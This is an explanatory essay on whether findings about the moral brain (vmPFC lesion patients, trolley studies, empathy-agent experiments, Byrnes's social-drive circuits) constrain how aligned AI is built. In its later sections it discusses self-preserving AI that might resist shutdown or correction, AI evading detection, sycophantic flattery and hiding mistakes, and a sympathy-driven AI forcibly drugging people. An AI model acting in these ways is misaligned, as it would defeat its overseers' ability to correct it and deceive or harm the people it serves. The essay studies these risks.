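# Whether findings about the moral brain constrain how aligned AI must be built

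## What the question asks

Moral cognition is the mental processes by which people judge acts right or wrong and act on those judgements. Neuroscientists study it by testing patients with brain damage, scanning healthy volunteers and modelling moral choice as computation. AI alignment is a younger field that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. The question is whether facts about how human brains produce moral behaviour limit how engineers could build an AI that behaves well.

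Much of the argument goes back to one patient, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot when writing for general readers and whom the clinical papers call EVR. He was in his thirties, a husband and father with a good job at a home-building firm, when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was mainly to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the forehead that researchers link to emotion and valuation. Elliot's intelligence scores stayed in the superior range. When Damasio's team asked whether he would steal if nobody could find out, he answered much as the laboratory staff did, and he reasoned maturely in a standard interview about moral dilemmas. Yet he lost one job after another, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner despite warnings, went bankrupt and divorced twice. After listing plenty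 of sensible ways to handle a social problem in one test, he said he still would not know what to do. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that Damasio and his colleague Paul Eslinger coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for the change. Damasio also described it as "to know but not to feel", a phrase that May, Workman and colleagues quote in their review *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*.

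Some researchers think that a language model is in Elliot's position. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio works, calls AI agents "by their very nature sociopathic" because developers teach them to predict human emotions and respond suitably, but they feel nothing. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, describes how internal features tied to fear or sadness become active while a model processes a frightening or sad text. This activity stops when the conversation ends, and a memory system that keeps only a written summary restores the facts without it. Glover calls this "precisely the deficit" of Damasio's brain-damaged patients.

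There is some test evidence for such a gap. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standard psychological tests and reported strong cognitive empathy (knowing what another person feels) but affective empathy (being moved by it) well below the human level. But a model's score depends on the text it produces, so the score alone cannot show what is going on inside the model.

The word "sociopath" also covers two kinds of people. May and colleagues point out that adults with vmPFC damage lack the gut feelings that help a person decide what to do in the moment, even in card games or when choosing a restaurant, but unlike psychopaths, they are not callous or remorseless. Nerantzi, a legal scholar, instead takes the psychopath as the model and quotes the convict Jack Abbott, who wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading". An AI that resembled Elliot would make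 poor decisions with no ill will, while one that resembled Abbott might decide very efficiently and not care whom it hurt, so the two may need different remedies.

### Alignment, value learning and reward

Being aligned is more than following instructions. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what brain science might contribute, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) want systems that "do what we mean, not what we say". Crable imagines a surgery-booking program that begins to favour patients whose insurance pays more over sicker patients. Its makers didn't ask for that and may not have thought to forbid it.

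Since nobody can write down everything people care about, many researchers use value learning, in which the system infers what people value from their choices, ratings, words or other data. Elliot's history is a reason to doubt that this is enough. He still had the knowledge, but it no longer guided his decisions. An AI might likewise predict human moral judgements very accurately but use the predictions for some other purpose.

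In many AI systems the thing that does the steering, at least during training, is reward. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The number often comes late. A model may take thousands of steps on a programming problem before it produces an answer that anyone can grade. A value function shortens the wait by estimating, at any point on the way, how much reward lies ahead. For a situation s it is

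V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the steps that follow, E is the average over the ways things might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A chess player who loses a piece need not finish the game to know that something went wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads SSI, gave his chess example in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He also recalled reading about a patient much like Elliot who could take hours to choose his socks. He suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some way that evolution hardcoded, but he did not conclude that an AI must have emotions. He thought a model might pick up the same thing from its training text, though that was "not 100% obvious", and that engineers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one,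 "just more slowly". So even someone who draws a lesson for AI from the patient's case can take that lesson to be about efficiency.

Developers of the leading models in 2026 train them in several stages, none of which starts from a brain. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Sutskever describes that text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", and it includes a great deal of moral talk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a known side effect of this method, in which models drift towards sycophancy and tell raters what they already believe instead of what is true. Developers also use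 feedback from AI, with a model judging answers against a list of written principles. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, one of the approaches to value alignment that Richter (2026) discusses in *Limitations of Computational Morality*. Further reinforcement learning rewards success on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that runs.

Richter traces artificial neural networks to a simplified model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. The standard learning procedure, backpropagation, measures the gap between the network's output and the desired output and changes the connections to shrink it. But developers use this procedure because it works, and no step in it is meant to copy the vmPFC, guilt, or the distress people feel at another's pain. Something similar may have arisen unplanned, but that is a separate question.

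### What scans and lesions can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells have been working harder. A volunteer in the scanner does two tasks that ideally differ in only one respect. In experiments by Jorge Moll's group, which May and colleagues describe, people judged moral statements such as "The elderly are useless" and neutral ones such as "The elderly sleep more at night". The vmPFC was among the regions that were more active for the moral statements.

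An imaging finding of this kind is a correlation between a brain region and a task. The region may produce the moral judgement, or it may react to an unpleasant sentence while the judgement is made elsewhere. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, raises this doubt about imaging studies of moral decisions in general.

In a lesion study, researchers find people who have lost a brain region to a tumour, a stroke or an injury, give them a task and compare their answers with other people's. For *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, twelve healthy people, and twelve with brain damage outside the vmPFC. They included the last group because any brain injury might change how a person answers. If only the vmPFC patients differ, the location of the damage is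 the likely explanation. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, describes a more convincing pattern called a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs ability A but not ability B, and damage to a different area impairs B but not A.

Unlike scanning, lesions can identify regions that are necessary for a function and not merely involved in it, write Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. But "necessary" is easy to read too strongly. If damage to region X impairs ability Y, that damage is enough to cause the impairment, but damage elsewhere may cause it too, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* explains. A tumour can also affect more than the function being studied. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Sutskever's use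 of the patient because the injury may have disrupted thinking as well as emotion, in which case the patient's bad decisions do not show what emotion alone contributes.

The need is also one that human brains have, and it may depend on how they are built. A petrol car stops if its fuel line is cut. An electric car has no fuel line, but it still needs a supply of energy. Elliot's surgeon may have removed something like the fuel line, which only some designs need, or something like the energy supply, which they all need. Studying more patients couldn't show which, because they all have the same kind of brain.

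### The trolley cases

Researchers have gathered much of their data on moral judgement with a small set of invented stories called sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person saves several. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people find this acceptable. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people reject it. Both cases trade one life for five, so people's answers must differ for some other reason, such as the physical contact or the use of a person as a means. This made the pair attractive to experimenters. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his collaborators had volunteers judge both kinds of dilemma in an fMRI scanner, which began a long run of similar studies.

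Researchers in this literature call approving the sacrifice a "utilitarian" judgement, after the ethical theories that weigh total welfare, and rejecting it a "deontological" one, after those that treat some acts as forbidden whatever good they do. The labels describe only the answers. Someone who would push the man may never have thought about total welfare, and may simply not mind pushing him.

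Researchers use these stories to record what people say ought to happen in a situation they will never face. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts them with economic games, in which players make real decisions and win or lose real money. Elliot's problem was his conduct, since his spoken judgements were mostly fine. Koenigs and colleagues found that patients like him do depart from other people's answers on cases like the footbridge, but abnormal answers to stories are a different problem from conduct that ruins a life. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because a language model can also give an impeccable answer about trolleys and then act differently when it controls a bank account.

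### Levels of analysis and kinds of constraint

Whether an AI must share something with the brain depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which can be illustrated by adding up a shop bill. The *computational* level is the problem to solve, which is to find the sum of the prices. The *algorithmic* level is the procedure. A shopkeeper with a pencil adds the right-hand column and carries the tens, while a till turns prices into binary numbers and keeps a running total. The *implementation* level is the physical means of carrying out the procedure, such as a brain and a pencil, or a chip. A till need not carry tens as a shopkeeper does, but both must reach the same total whatever order the goods come in, because that follows from the problem itself.

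The claim that people need an intact vmPFC to run their lives belongs at the implementation level. The claim that feelings mark some options as bad before reasoning has finished belongs at the algorithmic level. The question of why a social creature should need moral judgement at all belongs at the computational level, and its answer might also hold for machines. Researchers often move between these levels without saying so. Mineault and colleagues use the same levels to sort proposals for safer AI. They place working out the quantities that learning in the brain minimises at the computational level, and simulating a whole brain in biophysical detail at the implementation level. They doubt that any one level will be enough, because it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety.

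They advise copying selected strengths of the human mind and leaving out its biases and its tendency toward war. This makes the brain a source of good ideas but not a constraint, because an engineer could ignore those ideas and still build aligned AI another way.

Even if people need emotion to behave decently, that might not constrain how AI must be built. People who think the mechanism matters little judge an AI by what it does, or by the functional roles inside it, which engineers could implement in many ways. Many of them are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of.

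Others look to the brain for *evidence about the target*, meaning findings that help identify what people value but leave open how to build the AI. For example, if an experiment could show that people who refuse to push the man are weighing his death, and not just recoiling from the shove, that would affect what an AI ought to learn from their refusal.

A *conditional requirement* is the claim that an AI needs a particular internal mechanism if its makers build and train it in a brain-like way. One example is the view that a brain-like AI would need rewards modelled on human social drives. Someone can hold this view without taking a position on present language models, which makes it hard to refute by citing those models.

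In the strongest sense, a finding constrains AI by identifying a *required mechanism*, one found in the human brain that no AI can be aligned without. A single aligned AI that lacked the mechanism would refute such a claim, though critics would have to show that the system was aligned and had not merely behaved well so far. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Damasio, come close to making this kind of claim in *Science Robotics* (2023). They hold that an AI needs feelings or a vulnerability of its own, and that "fully empathic AI is necessary" to prevent sociopathic robots.

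## The view that an AI needs feelings or vulnerability of its own

Damasio developed this view with several of his co-authors on the *Science Robotics* paper, including the neuroscientist Kingson Man, the psychologist Jonas Kaplan of the University of Southern California, and the lead author, Leonardo Christov-Moore of the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica.

Their argument starts from human sociopaths, who they say have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. That premise depends on clinical research on psychopathy. On their account, an AI has at most cognitive empathy, since nothing bad happens to it when a user suffers. More training of the same sort would strengthen an ability that sociopaths already have, so the AI's makers must add affective empathy. Damasio, whom Crable quotes, wants an empathic AI to choose its actions as though whatever hurts or helps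 other people also happened "to itself".

Kaplan points out in the same article that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also do harmful ones. A rule against favouring well-insured surgical patients, for example, helps only if somebody thought to write it. If the AI counted any patient's pain against a plan, it would have a reason to avoid that mistake and many others that no one had listed. This is the most attractive part of the view, and it would hold even if the comparison with sociopaths turned out to be loose.

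On this view, an AI must be vulnerable, because it cannot treat harm to others as harm to itself if nothing can harm it.

### Machines that look after themselves

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed a way to give an AI feelings and vulnerability of its own. Living things survive through homeostasis, which keeps body conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that supports life. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how that process is going, and think they help steer behaviour. They want machines that aim to preserve themselves and have bodies made partly of soft materials, and they cite work on stretchable electronic skins that detect and locate damage. A tear in such a skin might lower an internal "health" variable, which the machine would then act to restore. Damasio has received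 a US patent for the idea. In Crable's account of it, bad actions would also upset the balance of the machine's internal variables, and good actions would steady it.

An internal reading would count only if it affected what the system does. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) separates variables that directly affect control from "passive telemetry". A robot that only logs its battery level for an engineer has telemetry, while one that slows down and looks for a charger as the level falls is regulating itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) restates Man and Damasio's argument and adds that the medium does not matter, so long as the system cannot opt out of the variable and depends on it to keep operating. On this version, the view requires a certain function rather than a biological body, and a program might have that function if it could run out of something it needs.

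### The food-sharing experiment

Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University tested part of the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They based their simulation on experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them has any. An agent called the Possessor has food and an agent called the Partner has none. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. A high level drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the episode ends and the simulation restarts.

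The Possessor learns by reinforcement, with the reward

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where D_t is its "drive" at step t, a number that grows as the body moves away from its ideal state, and β is a scaling constant. Becoming less hungry therefore earns a reward, and becoming hungrier costs something. In two of the four conditions Yoshida and Man coupled the agents, so that the Possessor's drive became

D = D_possessor + 0.5·D_partner

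They also varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food when the Partner is low |

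A single step shows why. Suppose a fed agent has a drive of 0, a hungry one has a drive of 1, and only the Partner is hungry. (The drives in the experiment were about 0.05 and 3, which changes the size of the rewards but not the pattern.) With coupling, the Possessor's drive is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it passes the food and stays well fed itself, its drive falls to 0 and it earns 0.5β. Without coupling, its drive stays at 0, so it earns nothing.

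Passing food also carries a risk, because the Possessor gives up its own meal and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, which lowers its expected reward by 0.1β. The expected reward for sharing is then 0.4β with coupling and −0.1β without it, while the reward for eating is 0 in either case. An agent that regulates only its own energy therefore does best never to share, even if it can see the Partner's hunger.

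Yoshida and Man found the same difference in two harder settings. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other. In the other, both agents roamed a field, and either could become too weak to move. One coupled agent took a food pellet to its stranded companion, which then started moving again. Agents without coupling did not help in either setting.

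### Agents modelled on the empathic brain

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has copied the brain more closely, using spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send brief pulses as nerve cells do. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) gave an agent "artificial pain". The agent predicts where each move will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, its controls malfunction, so that a command to go right sends it left, and the gap between prediction and result counts as pain. The agent also turns red, and because it sees its own colour while in pain, its network learns to link the two, much as mirror neurons are thought to link doing an action with seeing it done. When a companion later turns red, the agent's own pain neurons fire. By trial and error it learns to press a switch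 that lets the companion escape, and its reward is the end of its own pain.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, made an agent choose between rescuing a companion and finishing its own task. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching its own goal and lost 1 for each step. Helping required little sacrifice. Shared distress lowered a simulated dopamine signal, and relieving that distress produced an extra reward. With empathy at 95% of its maximum, the trained agent went to the rescue in every episode. At 70% it did so in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below it never did.

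Zhao and colleagues then put three agents among ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent a reward of 6 but subtracted 4 from the agent that cleared it, so each had a reason to wait for the others. Highly empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts, against 6.7 for agents trained to share their rewards and 4.3 for ordinary reinforcement learners. But with empathy set to zero, the brain-inspired agents cleared only about 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the ordinary learners, which had no empathy mechanism either. The systems must therefore differ in other ways too, and empathy may not explain the whole lead. The group also tried the model on two small humanoid robots. One called out "Stop it!" when a person bent the other's arm, although it received the other robot's joint signals directly and did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

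### A feeling or a goal

These experiments support the claim that knowing about another's need is not enough to make an agent help. It is harder to infer from them that the agent must have feelings. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the term 0.5·D_partner made the difference between sharing and not sharing. Yoshida and Man call this term affective empathy, but the program would run identically if an engineer called it a bonus for keeping the Partner fed. They conclude that the minimal requirement is "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others", which is a weaker claim than the one in the sociopathy argument.

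The later paper *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction more sharply. In its model, one module predicts what a partner will do, and a separate weight, λ, sets how much the partner's welfare counts. Improving the predictions did little to make agents with a low λ cooperate reliably. But the researchers set λ by hand, and they acknowledge that the model can show what concern for others does "but not where it comes from".

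Zeng's group has also built an agent that rescues others without sharing their pain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its task on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent estimates how its action would change the trapped person's prospects, adds that change to its reward, and is penalized for needless damage. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, an agent rewarded only for reaching its own goal never saved anyone, while the full system did so 99.8% of the time. The method worked on ordinary neural networks as well as spiking ones. In another layout, the agent rewarded only for reaching its own goal also saved the person in 98.7% of cases, because the vat stood on its shortest route.

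Someone who holds Damasio's view could reply that the agent learned what being trapped means by getting stuck in vats itself. That's true, and Tong and colleagues consider it important. But the agent learned an estimate of lost opportunities from the experience, and nobody labelled any part of its design as distress.

A bolder reply is that there is no further ingredient. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) defends a deflationary account on which a feeling is a state that is good or bad for the agent, has its own distinct quality and takes priority over unfelt states. The account ties feelings to the regulation of several needs, which an agent must keep separate because plenty of water does not make up for a lack of food. If this is right, "only a goal" and "a feeling" may describe the same thing in some machines. But the claim that AI needs feelings would then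 be weaker, and many people who think mechanism matters little could accept it. Man and Damasio wanted more in 2019. In a passage quoted in *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they complain that robots cannot experience their internal state "in a mental space".

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about it. Without an answer, an experiment on hungry programs cannot show that a feeling caused their behavior. Yoshida and Man do have good evidence that if you build an agent whose only motive is to regulate its own body, you must connect that motive to others before it will help them.

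### Vulnerability and shutdown

Vulnerability by itself does not produce kindness. Sociopaths get hungry, feel pain and die like everyone else. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents also had bodies to look after, and they let their partners starve.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how concern for others could grow out of vulnerability without an engineer programming it in. They define a terminal state as one the agent can't leave, and health as the likelihood of avoiding such states over some period. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, its means of acting or its way of choosing actions bring it closer to those states. In an unpredictable world, the best protection is to keep many options open, which they call empowerment. Other agents can widen those options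 by pooling resources and information, so the agent benefits from keeping them able to act. In time it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

The evidence for that last step is thin. Yoshida and Man's episodes ended if either agent went hungry for too long, but this did not lead the uncoupled agents to share. A defender could object that the reward formula has no penalty for an episode's end, so the Possessor never truly depended on the Partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more. It did so when the pet's states were part of what the agent represented, so the result again depends heavily on the designer's choices. And if care rests on dependence, it may last only as long as the dependence does, and a very capable AI might need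 people less and less.

A machine built to preserve itself might also object to being switched off. According to Crable, threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour could encourage it to evade detection. A self-preserving machine would always have that incentive. Man and Damasio's proposal makes self-protection a goal from the start, whereas Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The basic AI drives", which they cite, argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves as a means of achieving it.

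Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction". They answer that a powerful AI with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more willing to accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned how hard some losses are to undo to avoid drastic gambles. That caution would be valuable in a powerful system, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, because being switched off closely fits their definition of a terminal state, one from which the agent cannot recover by its own efforts. The more the agent dreads irreversible loss, the stronger this reason becomes. Engineers might avoid the problem by having the agent treat shutdown as a kind of sleep, but the 2025 paper reports no experiment on it.

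### Whom empathy leaves out

Even if an AI could share people's feelings, it might not treat them fairly. Jean Decety and Jason Cowell, who study the psychology and neuroscience of empathy, have argued that people feel more empathy for relatives and members of their own group, which can interfere with moral judgement. An AI that allocates hospital beds, for example, should not prefer the patient whose distress is easiest to see.

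Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say their agents model only the part of morality concerned with care and harm. A version of the problem appeared when they narrowed each agent's view to a three-by-three patch of the grid, and the most empathic agents cleared 6.8 snowdrifts instead of 8.5. Some of that drop may have occurred because agents couldn't see the snow, but Zhao and colleagues attribute it partly to agents no longer noticing one another.

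Empathy can also make an agent easier to deceive. In another test, a companion faked distress half the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, the empathic agent made 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and it reached its own goal only four times. Zhao and colleagues then had the agent check the companion's surroundings as well as its colour, and the pointless rescues stopped. They admit that the deception was crude and that a cleverer one would be harder to counter. The added check gave the agent cognitive empathy as well as emotional empathy. The agent therefore needed cognitive empathy, which the sociopathy argument treats as insufficient, to keep its shared feeling from misleading it.

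Moral judgement may not need empathy at all. *Not By Empathy Alone* quotes an argument in which I eat the last cookie on a plate. You may be delighted that I ate it, and I may share your delight, yet I still feel guilty because I should have offered it to you. If that is right, people can recognise greed without imagining how anyone feels. The example still involves guilt, so it counts more against empathy as the source of moral judgement than against emotion in general.

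Defenders can reasonably answer the charge of bias by pointing out that an engineer could give a stranger's hunger the same coupling weight, 0.5, as a friend's. Evolved animals can't choose their own weights in this way. But the fairness would then come from the engineer's principle about whose welfare counts, and the empathy mechanism would only implement that principle.

### Making something that can suffer

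If the proposal fully succeeds, it creates a machine for which things can go badly. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* describes an agent that moves "toward its own oblivion" when it misjudges how to meet its needs, and registers this as distressing feelings. It notes that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who ties consciousness closely to life, accepts that robots with real energy needs and bodies to maintain could be conscious. Training such machines by trial and error would mean letting them fail, perhaps millions of times.

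One response is to deny that regulation involves experience. *Interoceptive machine framework* uses ideas from consciousness science only as design tools, without implying that artificial agents have or will have subjective experience. A simulated robot whose "injury" is a counter that blurs its camera may well feel nothing. But this doesn't much help people who hold that real feeling is necessary for alignment. If the counter is enough to make the machine behave well, feeling was not required. If it isn't enough, making AI safe means making AI that can be hurt, and its makers would owe it some protection in return. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope for alignment with "sentient life" and not just human life, which could include the machines, but they do not say how much suffering would be acceptable in building them.

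## The view that a brain-like AI needs rewards modelled on human social drives

Yoshida and Man could couple their two agents with a single term in a formula because they had written the program and knew which variable held the Partner's hunger. An AI that forms its own concepts from experience has no such variable. Some pattern in its network may represent "this person is unhappy", but nobody put it there or labelled it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has worked since 2019 on how the human brain solves this problem, because he thinks the makers of some future AI will face it too.

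Byrnes's claim is conditional. He assumes that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and that it will learn by methods like the brain's. Such a system would have a reward function, and its programmers could put anything in it, but Byrnes argues that concern for others would not appear there by itself. If the reward in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by reinforcement, were always zero, the program would make random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. So the programmers must write a reward that leads to good motives, and people are the obvious working example to study.

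He doesn't recommend that anyone build brain-like AGI, which he thinks will probably kill everyone, and he compares his work to earthquake safety. He would be surprised if imitating biology were the best possible plan. Strictly, then, his requirement is for rewards that do the job of human social drives, and modelling them on those drives is his best guess at how to get them.

### A learner and its built-in teacher

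Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do little at birth, but it gradually learns to model the world, make plans and predict their outcomes. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its wiring. It produces reflexes, rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also has its own crude vision through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains this division for general readers.

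On this account, animals with similar learning machinery grow up to behave differently because their steering subsystems reward different things. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks. Human babies attend to faces and voices, and so learn language and social skills.

This works well for sticks and faces, which simple circuits can detect, but it's much harder to see how it could work for shame. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so to the rest of the brain they are like unlabelled database entries, such as Byrnes's example, "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". People feel terrible at the thought of an important scientist's contempt, yet no gene can refer to the pattern that will one day mean "important scientist" in a particular person's head. Byrnes treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, which is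 how symbols connect to things in the world.

His answer is a set of circuits he calls *thought assessors*, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he expects to find mostly in and around the striatum. Each one takes in activity from the cortex and tries to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or a burst of fear. It learns from its error:

error = actual reaction − predicted reaction

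Suppose a spider runs across the floor. An innate detector triggers a fear reaction of strength 0.9, but the assessor had predicted 0.2. The error of 0.7 strengthens the assessor's connections from whatever was then active in the cortex, including the learned concept of a spider. After many such errors, the word "spider" or the sight of a web is enough to make the assessor fire.

The assessor's output can also set off the reaction it predicts. Byrnes thinks this is essential and explains why in *Social drives 1* (2025). If only the innate detector could produce the punishment, closing your eyes would end it, and you would soon learn that a spider you can't see is harmless. A reward system that includes the assessors keeps punishing you while you believe the spider is there. In the same way, a friend's suffering can trouble you even when the friend is in another country.

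### From a frown to shame

Asterisk's example of the problem is a scientist who makes a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sketches a circuit that could produce the resulting shame. Byrnes first published it in 2024 and was still revising it in 2026.

The preparation begins in childhood. Detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact by switching on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a conspecific is a member of the same species). An assessor learns to predict this signal, which then also comes on when the scientist merely thinks about someone. Another assessor learns from his own bad moments to link the cortex's representation of feeling bad to the displeasure signal in the steering subsystem.

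Years later he shows a slide with an error on it, and the colleague looks at him and frowns. The eye contact draws his attention to the colleague and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of his own body. The part of his cortex that represents feelings then settles on displeasure, which fits the colleague. The assessor that learned from his own displeasure fires while the conspecific signal is on, so the circuit treats the displeasure as the colleague's. The circuit doesn't need any concept of a colleague, a slide or science to do this.

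How much this hurts depends on two further variables. One runs from friend to enemy, and the other is the jolt of bodily arousal that marks an encounter as important. Byrnes uses words and diagrams for this, but his description roughly amounts to

reward = a × f × p

where a is arousal, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems. With made-up numbers, an admired colleague's frown might give 0.8 × 1 × (−1) = −0.8. A passing stranger's would give 0.1 × 1 × (−1) = −0.1. If the colleague were a hated rival, f would be −1 and the frown would be worth +0.8.

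So far, the scientist might just be sorry that his colleague is unhappy. But people who make eye contact with him are usually thinking about him, so over the years the punishment very often comes just after the thought that someone important thinks badly of him. That thought becomes painful in itself. At home that evening, with nobody watching, he can wince at the memory of the slide.

Byrnes considers the general framework and the predictive circuits "rock-solid", but his account of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the assessor for other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. The vmPFC is part of the medial prefrontal cortex, so if he is right, a patient like Elliot might keep his concepts and innate reactions but lose some of the connections between them.

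### Why sympathy alone is dangerous

The same circuit has different effects depending on who the other person is and whether that person is thinking about you. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts these effects into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friend to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
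| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward is close to what the previous section called affective empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat shared feeling as what a sociopathic AI lacks, but Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive would be a strange kind of ruthless sociopath.

Byrnes's reason is that sympathy creates a desire for the world to contain more pleasure and less suffering. A person of ordinary abilities mostly acts on this desire by comforting friends. An AI that could reorganise society would look for the most effective means, which might be to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to replace humanity with matter arranged to feel bliss. It would treat people's protests only as a sign of displeasure, which the drugs would end. Byrnes sees a weak form of this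 in humans, whose sympathy gives them some motive to force an unhappy person into a happiness machine. The empathic agents in the previous section could not have revealed this problem, because they could relieve distress only by doing something helpful, such as pressing a switch.

Byrnes proposes Approval Reward as a counterweight. People who want their friends to admire them habitually imagine how they look to those friends, perhaps 10,000 times a day by his guess, and get a small reward each time. He thinks pride, self-image and attachment to social norms all grow out of this habit. Many of the resulting desires are about what sort of person one is being now, regardless of what happens later. Some people, for instance, try to act in ways that Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would admire, but they wouldn't want to brainwash the cartoon character into admiring them. An AI that took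 a similar pride in respecting people's wishes would have a reason to refuse the heroin drips, however much pleasure they produced.

But wanting approval also leads people to flatter, hide mistakes and take credit for other people's work. An AI that learned from human approval would probably find it easier to seem honest than to be honest, since people react to how it comes across. Byrnes would therefore give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that Approval Reward turns these into pride in being truthful and clear with others. The result would be something like a disagreeable nerd who advises people on the dangers of advanced AI. This is his favourite plan, but he admits that the mechanism is convoluted, and says he hates the plan and expects it to fail.

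### What not to copy

Byrnes warns against copying every human instinct. These instincts have only operated in creatures with human bodies that grow up in a human culture at human speed, and they might produce different behaviour in an AI. Some are also bad, so he would leave out bloodlust and the craving for status. He also suggests permanently setting the friend-or-enemy variable to "friend", which would remove spite. Such an AI could still stand up to a bully out of concern for the victim.

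Even leaving out spite could cause trouble. In Byrnes's circuit, people read others' feelings using assessors trained on their own feelings. An AI that had never felt spite might therefore fail to recognize it in others, so he thinks the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He also has not settled whether his preferred route to honesty requires the AI to have human-like emotions. If it does, his proposal is much closer to Damasio's than it first appears.

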